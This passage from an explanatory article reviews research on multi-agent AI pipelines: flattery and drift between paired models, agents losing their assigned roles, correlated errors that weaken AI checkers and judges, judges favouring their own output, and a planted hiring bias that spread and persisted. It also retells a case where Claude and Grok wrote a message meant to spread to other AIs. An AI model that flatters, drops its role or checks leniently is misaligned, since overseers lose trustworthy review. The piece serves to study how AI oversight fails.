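| Grok 4.1 | −0.041 | +0.025 | −0.278 |

Replacing a copy with a different model could therefore raise or lower flattery, depending on the replacement. The feedback model with gains of 1.2, 0.7 and 0.9 predicts this too, although the flattery scores are averages over whole debates, not gains. The three models that made their partners more flattering also became more flattering as the debates went on. GPT-4o mini's score rose from 0.35 in the first three turns to 0.53 in the last three. Grok also started at 0.35 but fell to 0.15.

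In a debate on school uniforms between GPT-4o mini and Gemini Flash Lite, Gemini began with mild appreciation, GPT returned it, and the argument gave way to mutual praise. In later turns, Gemini repeatedly called GPT's dedication "truly inspiring", and GPT thanked it for an "enriching exchange". The two models come from different companies, but both tend to flatter, so neither curbed the other's praise.

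Claude Haiku tends to comment on the conversation itself. In self-play it scored 0.331 for such comments, against 0.116 for Qwen, the next highest of the models that Ko and Geiping single out. In a debate with Gemini Flash Lite about banning cell phones, Claude asked whether the two had tested their consensus or were merely reinforcing it. Gemini praised this as a "critical metacognitive insight" and began to analyze the conversation too. Claude later described the pattern they were in, and Gemini accepted the description and carried on.

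In this debate, questioning an easy consensus became another way of drifting, as the agents talked less about phones and more about themselves. A developer might still welcome a partner that questions consensus, but a checker that asks whether anyone has tested the login fix is useful only if somebody then runs the test.

Across the debates generally, average agreement rose from 0.279 in the first three turns to 0.688 in the last three, and the share of rebuttals fell from 0.157 to 0.061. The agents also reused more of each other's words and moved further from the opening remark, even though their instructions put them on opposite sides. This shift fits the closed-loop view. But the differences in flattery and in comments about the conversation show that the choice of partner still matters.

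### Opinions did not keep growing more extreme

If copies reinforce each other's habits, we would expect their opinions to escalate too. To test this, Ko and Geiping asked the agents after every turn to rate six statements about the topic from 1 to 5.

When the agents had no assigned side, Grok settled on a supportive stance and Claude Haiku settled below the scale's midpoint of 3. Self-play did not consistently make stances more extreme. Two copies of a model can apparently exaggerate each other's style, using more and more slogans or thanks, while their opinions on the topic change little.

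In mixed-play with assigned sides, Gemini, GPT and Qwen tended to move toward neutral answers whether they had started as supporters or opponents. Some GPT agents assigned to oppose a policy came to support it, while Grok kept an extreme stance throughout. So a different partner did not reliably lead to a compromise. The agents rated their own stances, but asking them how correct each statement was, instead of whether they agreed with it, gave very similar results.

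In a pipeline, it might be worse for an agent to switch sides than to hold its opinion more strongly. An agent told to oppose something is roughly like a checker, and a checker that ends up supporting the work, even moderately, has stopped doing its job.

### Free conversations between Claude and Grok

Debates give agents a topic, which may limit the stranger kinds of drift. A February 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, describes conversations without a set topic. The experimenter let models talk, mostly with copies of themselves, for 30 turns from open-ended prompts such as "Go wherever feels right". Copies of GPT-5.2 kept designing frameworks and numbering the versions. Even when asked to talk about climbing, they ended up exchanging the lines "Grades are local" and "Different gym, different scale". Copies of Grok drifted into incoherent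 text.

The experimenter then paired Claude Sonnet with Grok, expecting Grok to drive "poor Claude insane", but the two cooperated. Sonnet asked Grok to describe a color that nobody had seen, and Grok invented "synchroil", which it described as the color of mutual recognition between AIs. Together they wrote a covenant in its honor, performed a "rite of encoding", and wrote a message meant to spread the idea to any other AI that read it.

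Sonnet eventually objected that the two were "iterating on our own outputs" and suggested ending the conversation. Grok agreed, in the same mystical vocabulary, but they kept exchanging wave symbols and the words "Synchroil rests". A different partner had noticed the loop, as a developer would hope, but neither agent ended the exchange.

Other mixed pairings in the post ended differently. In one, the models began with a big question and became what the experimenter called a "policy factory", endlessly refining a set of rules. In another, elaborate goodbyes took up 30 to 50% of the turns. These transcripts show that mixed pairs can drift far without a task and that the ending varies with the pair, but not how often such drift happens or whether synchroil came more from Claude, Grok or the particular opening.

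In the comments, one reader thought that the prompts sounded "vaguely hippie-ish" and might invite spiritual endings. The experimenter replied that GPT had behaved similarly when asked about climbing, which answers the objection for GPT but not for Claude and Grok. Another reader noticed that instances of Claude Opus 4.5 seemed to treat each other as AIs from the start, and asked whether the software had used the system prompt that the post reported. This reader also questioned an ending in which one instance claimed to have been human all along. The experimenter had seen that ending only once, and a formatting error may have caused it.

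A third reader compressed the conversation files, because repetitive text shrinks more. The six files from mixed pairs shrank to between a third and a quarter of their size, while all but one of the others shrank to about a ninth or less. Mixed pairs could be repeating themselves much less than copies do, which would be good evidence for mixing, but the two groups are so clearly separated that it seems at least as likely that their files held different numbers of conversations, since long files usually compress better than short ones. Compressing single conversations of equal length could settle the question.

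### Customers that start talking like the seller

An agent can also drift by losing its role. In *Echoing* (2025), Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues at Salesforce looked for this failure, which they call echoing, in negotiations between customer and seller agents over hotel rooms, cars and industrial supplies. Each agent had its own tools, goals and private information, such as a maximum price.

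In one conversation, a customer agent on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro booked a room with a hotel agent on OpenAI's GPT-5. After the hotel confirmed the reservation, the customer confirmed it too and added, "We look forward to welcoming you to the Business Center Hotel!" In another, a customer on Gemini 2.5 Pro offered to include a backup camera in the car it was meant to buy. The seller, on GPT-4o, replied that this sounded like a great deal and started the paperwork.

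Shekkizhar and colleagues tested 66 configurations in more than 2,500 conversations, pairing each of 22 customer configurations with three sellers, which ran on GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some customer configurations differed only in how much the model reasoned before answering. The table gives echoing rates for some of the customer models. Ranges cover the three kinds of negotiation.

| Customer model | Echoing rate | Was any seller a copy? |
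|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64–73% | No |
| GPT-4o | 17–58% | One of three |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5% | No |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 9.1% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 5–13% | No |
| GPT-5 | 2–10% | One of three |

Shekkizhar and colleagues averaged their results over the three sellers and did not report same-model and mixed pairs separately, so their figures can't show whether customers echoed more when the seller was the same model. They estimated that using all 22 customer configurations as sellers would have taken about two million model calls instead of 250,000, so they left the effect of particular pairings to later work. A much smaller experiment would separate the effect of facing the same model from the effect of each model's own tendencies by pairing GPT-4o and GPT-5 customers with GPT-4o and GPT-5 sellers, with enough conversations in each of the four combinations.

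Echoing can occur between different models. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest echoing rate even though it never negotiated with itself, and two of its three partners came from another company. The choice of customer model made a large difference because models vary in how prone they are to losing their role. A developer could get the same benefit by using the less prone model on both sides.

The absolute rates are less certain because they depend on which model judged the transcripts. GPT-4o, the main judge, agreed with human reviewers in 91.1% of 150 conversations. But on another sample, GPT-4o found echoing in 28.0% of conversations, while GPT-4.1 found it in 46.2%. If GPT-4.1 is closer to the truth, echoing is considerably more common than the table shows.

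Echoing usually began late, at turn 7.6 on average. About 93% of all conversations ended in a completed deal, and the researchers looked for echoing only among those, so a developer who checked only whether the deal was completed would miss it.

Customers lost their role more often than sellers did. Shekkizhar and colleagues suspect that this is because developers train models to serve people, which is closer to the seller's role than the customer's. If so, the agents are drifting toward a way of speaking that nearly all assistants share, and a partner from another model family would offer little protection. *SPASM* (2026) suggests that once one agent leaves its role, its message stays in the other agent's context as an example, which the other may follow. That could happen with any partner. Requiring each agent to state its role in every message cut echoing to about 9% in the models tested,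 and this method does not depend on mixing models either.

A different partner changes where a long exchange ends, often shifting it toward the more dominant model's habits. Those habits may be better or worse than the ones they replace. If two copies of GPT-4o mini flatter each other, replacing one with Claude Haiku would probably reduce the flattery and add comments about the conversation. Gemini Flash Lite would probably make the flattery worse.

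## Whether a checker from another model catches what a copy misses

A copy may make a poor checker because it is prone to the same mistakes as the worker. A different model helps only if it makes mistakes in different places and doesn't make too many more of them.

### The arithmetic of correlated errors

Suppose k checkers score the same piece of work and the pipeline uses their average. Each checker's error has the same variance, v, a measure of how widely its scores miss the truth. The correlation between any two checkers' errors is ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the checkers always miss by the same amount. The variance of the summed errors contains k variances of v each and k(k − 1) covariances of ρv each. Dividing by k² gives the variance of the average:

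(v / k) × [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

With three checkers, the variance falls to 33% of a single checker's if ρ is 0, to 60% if ρ is 0.4, and only to 87% if ρ is 0.8. Adding more checkers never brings the variance below ρv, so at a correlation of 0.8, a hundred checkers would still leave 80% of a single checker's variance.

Averaging the results of several copies of a model can reduce random errors that differ between runs, but it can't remove a misconception that every copy has. In *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Parks and Alharthi (2026) had agents on one small Qwen model update a record through 12 steps. When four copies worked on each step and the pipeline combined their results, the total error was 57 to 59% of what a chain of single agents accumulated. If the copies' errors had been independent, it would have been about 50%, because averaging four independent errors cuts the variance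 to a quarter and the typical error to half.

### How alike different models' errors are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. It used 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from HELM, a leaderboard run by Stanford, and 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard. On HELM, the two models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which had ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

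Two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did two accurate models from different companies. In the HELM regression, sharing a company adds about 2 percentage points to the agreement rate, while having two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average adds about 13.5. On the Hugging Face data, sharing a company adds 6.6 points, the same increase in accuracy adds 5.0, and sharing a base architecture adds another 7.6.

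A different brand name doesn't guarantee a different model. On HELM, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

Some of the agreement between models may come from the questions. A plausible wrong option misleads every model, and if the answer key is wrong, two good models will be marked wrong for the same correct answer.

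Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a similarity measure that doesn't rise merely because both models are accurate. It takes the agreement between two models beyond what chance would produce, as a share of the most that could exist beyond chance:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

For example, two models might each be right on 80% of four-option questions. If their errors were independent, they would both be right on 64% of questions and choose the same wrong option on about 1.3%, so the expected agreement is 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80%, their similarity is (80 − 65.3)/(100 − 65.3), or about 0.42. The full measure also uses the probability that each model gives to each option.

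Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with others in its band from different developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks they used. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

They also had nine models mark other models' written answers as right or wrong without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% to 41%). This leniency extended beyond families. All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes were similar to their own, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 after controlling for accuracy. A checker from another company can therefore be too lenient if it makes similar mistakes to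 the worker.

The pattern also holds for more recent models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to pick the better response in each of 400 pairs with a known answer. They report how many independent judges a panel is equivalent to, which is k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ], the reciprocal of the averaging formula.

| Panel | Judges | Mean error correlation | Worth in independent judges | Majority vote right |
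|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models | 5 | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 3 | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier and five open models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The panel from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had the most strongly correlated errors. Errors of frontier models from different companies had an average pairwise correlation of 0.42, about the same as among the Gemini models. The correlation between a frontier model and a small open one was 0.07. Switching to a frontier model from another company therefore added little independence, while switching to a much weaker model added a lot but lowered accuracy. The mixed panel of 11 had the most independent errors, but its votes were slightly less accurate than those of the three frontier models. On a second set of 300 pairs about safety, where the frontier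 models had less of an advantage, the mixed panel was more accurate, at 71.3% to 68.0%.

None of these panels contained exact copies of a model. The closest were two Qwen judges that differed only in the random seed used for some extra training. Their errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models in the same experiment, a smaller gap than one might expect.

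Pairwise correlations can also understate how often every available checker misses the same error. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), all 15 models in a frontier pool were wrong on the same 16 of 480 questions. That is far more than their average pairwise correlation of 0.46 would predict, and the gap remained when the pool had only one model per company. With only 16 such questions, the true share could be anywhere from about 2 to 5%.

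*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an even higher average error correlation, 0.77, between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Averaging the three models' forecasts would therefore leave about 85% of one model's error variance. Forecasting errors are correlated partly because a surprising event makes everyone wrong in the same direction, but human forecasters' errors typically correlate at only 0.1 to 0.3.

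### What it takes to be a better checker

In a pipeline with one worker and one checker, the checker filters the worker's answers rather than averaging them. How well it filters depends on the share of right answers it accepts and the share of wrong answers it accepts.

Suppose the worker is right 70% of the time. The rates below are invented.

| Checker | Accepts right answers | Accepts wrong answers | Accepted answers that are right | Right answers lost per 100 |
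|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copy | 90% | 60% | 77.8% | 7 |
| A different, equally able model | 90% | 30% | 87.5% | 7 |
| A different, weaker model | 70% | 30% | 84.5% | 21 |

The verifier gain, the improvement over the worker's own 70%, is 7.8 points with a copy of the worker as checker, 17.5 with an able checker from another model, and 14.5 with a weaker checker from another model. The weaker checker gives a larger gain than the copy here, but it rejects three times as many correct answers. If the worker retries until the checker accepts an answer, it produces about 1.7 answers per accepted one with the weaker checker, against 1.2 with the copy.

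The accuracy of the accepted answers depends on the ratio of the checker's acceptance rate for right answers to its rate for wrong ones. Before checking, the odds that an answer is right are 7 to 3. The checker multiplies those odds by its ratio, which is 1.5 for the copy, 3 for the able outside model and 2.3 for the weaker one. The weaker model would lose its advantage over the copy if it accepted more than about 47% of wrong answers. The two rates matter more than which company made the checker, and a developer can measure them for each candidate with a few hundred answers of known quality.

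Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found that independence can matter less than people assume. They studied how often two models accept the same false claim. If one model accepts a share p₁ of false claims and the other a share p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

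The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. If each model accepts 20% of false claims, both accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time with a correlation of 0.36, and 8.2% of the time with a correlation of 0.26. But if the second model accepts 25% of false claims, the overlap at the lower correlation rises to 9.5%, which removes most of the benefit.

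The two correlations in that example are the averages Gorbett and colleagues measured within and across families, using 15 open models and five sets of claims. The overlap fell from 9.8% within families to 8.9% across them. They read the models' judgments with probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity. With a second type of probe, the overlap was slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%). Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of pair evidently matters far more than whether the two models come from different families.

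However, their models all judged fixed claims, while a checker in a pipeline reads reasoning that the worker wrote. Gorbett and colleagues note that errors may be more correlated in that setting. In a pipeline, a copy could therefore have a disadvantage that this experiment didn't measure.

They also offer a partial test for shared errors that needs no answer key. The developer asks both models, in separate questions, about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, the test caught 30 to 78% of the false claims that both models accepted. It can't catch cases where both models confidently hold the same wrong view, which are the errors a developer would most like to find.

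### Models checking themselves, their relatives and strangers

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest direct comparison of copies and other models as checkers. It tested 37 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on nine benchmarks, ranging from Sudoku and competition mathematics to common sense and graduate-level science. One model answered a question, then a checker read the question and answer, reasoned step by step, and marked the answer correct or incorrect. The checker could be the same model, a different-sized model from the same family, or a model from a different family.

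Lu and colleagues introduced verifier gain to compare these arrangements. It predicts how much accuracy would improve if the pipeline kept drawing new answers until the checker accepted one. To test the prediction, they ran all 144 solver-checker pairings of 12 models, with up to ten attempts per question. The predicted gains tracked the real ones, more closely with ten attempts than with three.

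Models gained least from checking their own answers, more from checking answers by other models in their family, and most from checking answers from other families. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. In two generations of Qwen, training for reasoning similarly made models better at solving problems and at checking other families' answers, but more likely to accept their own wrong answers.

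Checkers seem to miss errors partly because their own solutions resemble the worker's. Lu and colleagues compared embeddings of different models' solutions and found that checkers accepted more wrong answers when their solutions were closer to the worker's, even among models from different families.

This is good evidence for using an outsider as the checker, but three features of the design make the advantage hard to size.

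The reported averages compare checkers on different work. A strong model checks only a strong model's answers when it checks itself, but it also checks many weak answers when it checks other families. Weak answers leave more room for improvement. For example, a checker that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones raises accuracy among accepted answers by 25 points if the worker is right half the time, but by only about 6 points if the worker is right 90% of the time. A strong model's remaining errors are also probably subtler, which could make them harder for any checker to catch. To compare checkers, a developer would want to keep the same worker and change only the checker.

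Stronger models may also have already checked their work while answering. Lu and colleagues searched the workers' answers for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait", and found them in 96% of answers from Qwen3 and 73% from the DeepSeek models, but only 1 to 2% from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A second check by the same model adds little if the model checked its answer the first time. That would limit the gain from a copy even if the copy had no special blind spots, and the remedy would still be to use a different checker.

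Lu and colleagues counted a base model and its further-trained version as separate families, so "a different family" did not always mean an unrelated model. Their DeepSeek models were Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained on its own reasoning data. Different training on the same base may therefore be enough to make a useful checker, or the averages may understate the advantage of an unrelated one.

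The kind of task also made a clear difference. Gains were larger for mathematics and logic puzzles, where checking an answer can be easier than finding it, as with a Sudoku. They were smaller for questions of fact, where the checker needs to know the same fact as the worker. A different model helps with these questions if it knows something the worker doesn't, and more reasoning can't replace that knowledge.

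### Reviewing code with stronger models

Tests with frontier models are smaller, and their results are less clear. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 wrote and reviewed solutions to 116 medium and hard programming problems. The reviewer read the problem and the draft, then wrote a final program, but couldn't run code. The table gives the share of final programs that passed hidden tests.

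| Writer | No review | Claude reviews | GPT reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

On GPT's drafts, Claude did better as a checker than a copy of GPT, but by only six problems. Claude repaired 26 failing programs and broke 5 working ones, while the GPT copy repaired 21 and broke 6, so the copy caught most of what Claude caught. On Claude's drafts, checking by GPT made the results worse. GPT repaired 3 programs and broke 13, while a copy of Claude repaired 3 and broke 3.

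Ability explains this pattern better than independence does. Claude was the stronger programmer and the better reviewer of both models' work. In one case, GPT replaced Claude's working method for finding running medians with a new one that failed. The best choice on these problems was to let Claude write the program and skip the review. Neither model's review of Claude's draft raised the pass rate, and review increased the cost per problem from about 23 cents to 38 or 39 cents.

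The design probably exaggerates the harm, because the reviewer always had to submit a final program and never simply accepted or rejected the draft. Some repairs were also trivial. In one, Claude only removed formatting marks that had stopped the testing software from reading GPT's program. Xiang and colleagues suggest asking the reviewer to decide whether a change is necessary before writing one.

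*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) examines how a developer who can run two reviews instead of one should use them. Song took 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6 (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. The reviewers were fresh sessions of Claude, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and two Gemini models. One review by Claude plus one by another model found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by Claude found 42.7%. The errors found by Claude and by another model overlapped by 37 to 46%, compared with 52% for two sessions of Claude.

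One Claude review plus one GPT-5.4 review did not find significantly more than two GPT-5.4 reviews, so the apparent advantage of mixing models may simply reflect GPT-5.4's ability as a reviewer. The cheapest non-Claude reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored no better than a Claude copy, so the benefit again depended on the reviewer's ability.

Song's comparison has two weaknesses. The errors were planted, and Claude has no obvious reason to miss an error it would not have made itself, so the experiment may understate how often a copy misses its own model's errors. The records of the Claude reviews are also poor. Song excluded one run after finding most of its text inside the script that had written the files, and could not confirm that the remaining records were unedited model output.

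Copies and other models may both be bad at reviewing realistic code. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) asked five recent models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, whether finished changes to real software projects worked, without revealing who had written them. The models were right 53% of the time. A reviewer that accepts 85% of correct changes and 79% of faulty ones would score 53% on an even mixture of the two. If the worker is right 70% of the time, such a reviewer raises the share of accepted work that is correct to only 71.5%. Replacing one reviewer of that quality with another would help very little, whatever the correlation between them. Mixed panels of reviewers have also missed the same security flaws.

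### Whether models favor their own work

A copy might also prefer its own writing and so be lenient about errors it could have spotted. Researchers call this self-preference. It is hard to measure because a judge may choose its own answer for other reasons. The answer may be the better one, or the judge may choose a wrong answer because it can't solve the problem, in which case it might have chosen another model's wrong answer just as readily.

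In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026), a stricter baseline reduced measured self-preference on a set of mathematics problems from 29.4% to 4.4% for Llama-3.3-70B, and from 46.6% to 18.9% for Qwen-2.5-7B. Much of the self-preference measured before was apparently due to poor judgment rather than a bias toward the model's own output.

*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reviews the measurements since 2024 and describes self-preference as real but small, uneven, and mostly a matter of style. Among 20 judges that compared answers of equal quality, eight favored their own and nine favored the other model's. Judges' preference for their wider model family seems somewhat steadier, ranging from 3.4 to 8.4 points across four families of open models.

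A judge may favor text because it wrote the text or because the style is familiar. Hiding the worker's name might help if authorship matters, but it does nothing if the cause is familiar style. In that case, a different model with a similar style could be just as lenient as a copy.

Evidence from medicine suggests that judges prefer their own answers because of style. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own answers to medical questions higher than outside judges ranked the same answers. The judges weren't told who had written each answer, and revealing the names slightly reduced the effect. A preference for familiar style would also fit the results of Lu and colleagues and of Goel and colleagues, whose checkers were lenient toward similar models as well as related ones.

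Familiarity doesn't fully explain self-preference, though. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) looked separately at the text most predictable to each judge, a common measure of familiarity. On a scale where 1 means no self-preference, judges still scored 1.48 on programming problems, but only 1.03 on health questions. The programming score was higher, at 1.88, when the judge recognized the answer as its own. But recognition might depend on style, since a judge presumably recognizes its most typical answers most easily.

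*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) had judges rate selections that carried no trace of any model's writing style. The judges showed no significant self-preference once the researchers controlled for quality and each judge's severity, but labeling an identical selection as the judge's own or as another's shifted its score. Leaving names out of a checker's prompt is therefore a sensible precaution, although it won't remove a preference for familiar writing.

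Changing the style of the answers or the question put to the judge can reduce a judge's preference for its own answers without a second model. According to *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, rewriting both answers in the same style cut this preference by a third to a half in one set of experiments. In another, judges favored their own answers when asked about style, but not when asked whether the answers matched the facts in supplied documents.

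## What happens in pipelines that have real tasks

In many pipelines, a checker comments on a worker's answer, the worker revises it, and the checker reads it again. An error the checker misses can then affect every later round, whereas with a single check it would affect only that answer. Ganesh and colleagues built such pipelines for three jobs, first with copies of one model and then with mixtures of different models.

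| | Code generation | Hiring | Peer review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 280 unfinished programs | 200 résumés, each in 40 versions | 1,950 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference |
| Agents that give scores | Reviewers for security, efficiency, correctness and readability | Evaluators for subject knowledge, experience, impact and readiness for the job | A pragmatist, a theorist and an empiricist |
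| Scale | 1 to 5 | 1 to 5 | 1 to 10 |
| Between rounds | A generator agent rewrites the code | The evaluators read each other's scores and reasons | One agent summarizes the reviews and another replies as the author |

Each pipeline ran for five rounds, and every run was repeated ten times with different random seeds. The models came from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Nvidia and Moonshot. Seven of them did all three jobs, and two coding models did only code generation.

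Ganesh and colleagues checked the scores for conformity (less spread), polarization (an average closer to one end of the scale) and inertia (smaller changes each round). Each check is yes-or-no, so a panel counts as conforming whether the variance of its scores falls by 5% or by 95%.

Inertia was the strongest of the three trends. Five rounds allow four changes in the average. If the changes shrank by a constant proportion and the fourth was a fifth the size of the first, each would be about 58% as large as the one before. At that rate, letting the panel continue forever would move the average only about 13% further than it had already moved.

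Rising scores in the code pipeline may reflect better code rather than drift, because the generator rewrites the program between rounds and reviewers should score a better program higher. A high average also leaves less room for reviewers to disagree. On a scale from 1 to 5, the variance can't exceed (m − 1)(5 − m), where m is the average, so the maximum falls from 3 to 1.75 as the average rises from 4 to 4.5. Hiring is a cleaner test of drift because the résumé stays the same from round to round.

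### Flaws that grew in approved code

The unfinished programs come from a collection designed to provoke security flaws. One might stop at the start of a function that loads a page from a web address, where a careless programmer would forget to check the address for malicious content. Ganesh and colleagues scanned the results with CodeQL, a tool that detects known kinds of flaw, but used the scans only to measure how well the pipeline did. The agents had to find the flaws by reading the code.

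The overall rate of flaws in the code fell by up to 50%, even though the reviewers were copies of the model that had written it. A same-model pipeline can therefore improve its own work over several rounds without an outside check, at least when the first draft is poor and each reviewer has something different to look for.

But certain flaws became more common in the code that the reviewers approved, which Ganesh and colleagues define as code with an average score of at least 3. One was unsafe redirection, in which a program forwards visitors to any address that a link specifies, so an attacker can use a trusted site to send people to a malicious one. Another was log injection, which lets an attacker write false entries into a program's records. The same flaws became more common in several models' pipelines.

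Ganesh and colleagues blame both the generator, which kept introducing the flaws, and the reviewers, which became too confident to notice them. Once a panel had judged a program ready, it tended to miss flaws that the generator put back in a later round. This is close to self-reinforcing drift, because early approval makes later approval more likely. A developer who looked only at the falling total would not see it.

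The approval threshold makes it harder to tell how much the reviewers were at fault. If the security reviewer gives a program 1 and the other three give it 4, the average is 3.25 and the program counts as approved despite the security reviewer's objection. The number of approved flaws can also grow because reviewers approve more programs. Suppose they approve 100 programs in the first round, 10 of them with a redirection flaw, and 200 in the last round, 16 of them with the flaw. The share of approved programs with the flaw falls from 10% to 8%, but the number of flawed programs that a company would release rises by 60%.

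### A bias that outlasted its source

For the hiring pipeline, Ganesh and colleagues made 40 versions of each résumé that differed only in the languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies listed at the end. These details hinted at the applicant's gender and ethnicity. They then gave one evaluator a prompt telling it to infer both, favor some groups over others, and justify its scores in purely professional terms. After two rounds, they removed the biased prompt.

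The bias spread quickly to the other evaluators and remained after the prompt was gone. Some of the hobbies could matter for the job, since building computers is more relevant to software testing than playing golf. But that can't easily explain the bias, because panels without a biased evaluator reviewed the same résumés and didn't show it.

The effect may have persisted because the biased arguments stayed in every agent's context after the biased prompt was removed, along with the scores those arguments had already changed. In each round, the evaluators received the discussion so far, with instructions to find their own earlier position in it. Ganesh and colleagues attribute the persistence to inertia, which describes the pattern well but doesn't explain why the panel failed to recover. Deleting the biased evaluator's messages when removing its prompt would show how much of the effect came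 from the old text.

The biased evaluator also had an unfair advantage in the discussion. It was instructed to write "with confidence and authority", to avoid words such as "may" and "perhaps", and, in later rounds, to argue against evaluators who had scored a candidate differently. The ordinary evaluators had no such instructions, and their prompts allowed them to revise or keep their scores. An accidental bias, without instructions to persuade, would presumably spread less.

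In a further test on one Qwen3 model, bias in early rounds changed the final scores far more than the same bias in later rounds, and a longer period of bias had a larger lasting effect. Pipeline builders therefore have reason to worry most about what enters at the start. The Anthropic engineer who kept technical detail out of the planner's job had the same concern.

### Research fields that moved apart

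In peer review, the average scores of different research fields moved further apart over the rounds. Ganesh and colleagues interpret this as a mild preference turning into unequal standards. The same fields gained or lost under every model they tested, so the models seem to amplify a shared bias. In terms of the feedback model, replacing one of these models with another would change the gain but leave it above 1.

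A widening gap could still be fair, though. Some fields may have submitted weaker papers, and a panel that learns from discussion should separate strong papers from weak ones more clearly. The sample makes this harder to judge because it includes every paper the conference chose for a talk or spotlight and every paper the editors rejected without review. Comparing the panel's scores with those human reviewers gave the same papers would help distinguish better judgment from growing prejudice.

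### Sixteen mixed pipelines

Ganesh and colleagues then tested 16 mixed-model pipelines. Six wrote code, covering every way to assign one of three models as the generator and another as the reviewers. Four assessed résumés using four evaluators, each a different model, and a different evaluator received the biased prompt in each pipeline. The other six reviewed papers, with three models swapping the roles of author, summarizer and reviewer.

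The same problems appeared in all three jobs. Particular flaws still grew in the code, the biased evaluator still influenced the others, and the gaps between research fields still widened. Conformity, polarization and inertia also appeared in the mixed pipelines. Different random seeds slightly changed the scores and the wording of the code, but the same failures recurred.

The hiring result is the most informative about copies. Shared weights are evidently not necessary for one agent's bias to take over a panel, since the three other agents ran on different models from the biased evaluator and still picked up its bias. The bias spread through arguments in plain English, which any model can read, unlike the links between numbers and animals that Weckbecker and colleagues expect to be specific to each model.

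The code and peer-review results provide less evidence about convergence, because the agents giving the scores were still copies of each other. When a Qwen model wrote the code, for example, all four reviewers ran on Nvidia's Nemotron or all four ran on Kimi. These pipelines test whether a different worker model changes what happens, but they can't show whether reviewers running on different models would have conformed less.

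Ganesh and colleagues conclude that mixing models offers no noticeable benefit, but they plot the mixed and single-model results in separate charts and report no estimate of the difference. The problems persisted in the mixed pipelines, but mixing could still have made them smaller. In a hypothetical example, the number of approved programs with a redirection flaw rises from 5 to 20 when copies of the model that wrote the code review it, but only from 5 to 8 when a different model does. Both pipelines amplify the flaw, but the mixed one adds 3 flawed programs instead of 15.

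An experiment could measure the benefit of mixing models by changing only the reviewers' model, keeping the generator, the programs and the number of rounds the same, and comparing how many flawed programs are approved in the last round. It would also need to test reviewer groups made up entirely of copies of each model in the mixture. Ganesh and colleagues found that one Qwen3 model converged more strongly than the others, so any improvement from replacing some of its copies might come from using that model less rather than from variety.

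Their results rule out mixing as a cure. They also give good reason to expect only modest benefits where the models share a blind spot, since unsafe redirection grew in several of the single-model pipelines. Where the models' blind spots differ, the gains that Lu and colleagues found with checkers from other model families could carry over to a pipeline with several rounds.

### A designer and a programmer with no stopping point

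Basu, Haraldsson and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Conversational Patterns in Multi-agent Programming*, gave pairs of agents a much smaller job, which was to "write a mathematical game of Fibonacci" (the number sequence in which each term is the sum of the previous two). In each pair, a designer made suggestions and a programmer replied with C code. The researchers let them continue for up to 10,000 iterations and compiled the programs only afterwards, so the agents never learned whether their code worked.

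They tested 12 pairings of seven open models. In the table, the designer comes first.

| Pair | Correct program | Iterations spent repeating |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 and a copy | From the first iteration to the last | 7,655 |
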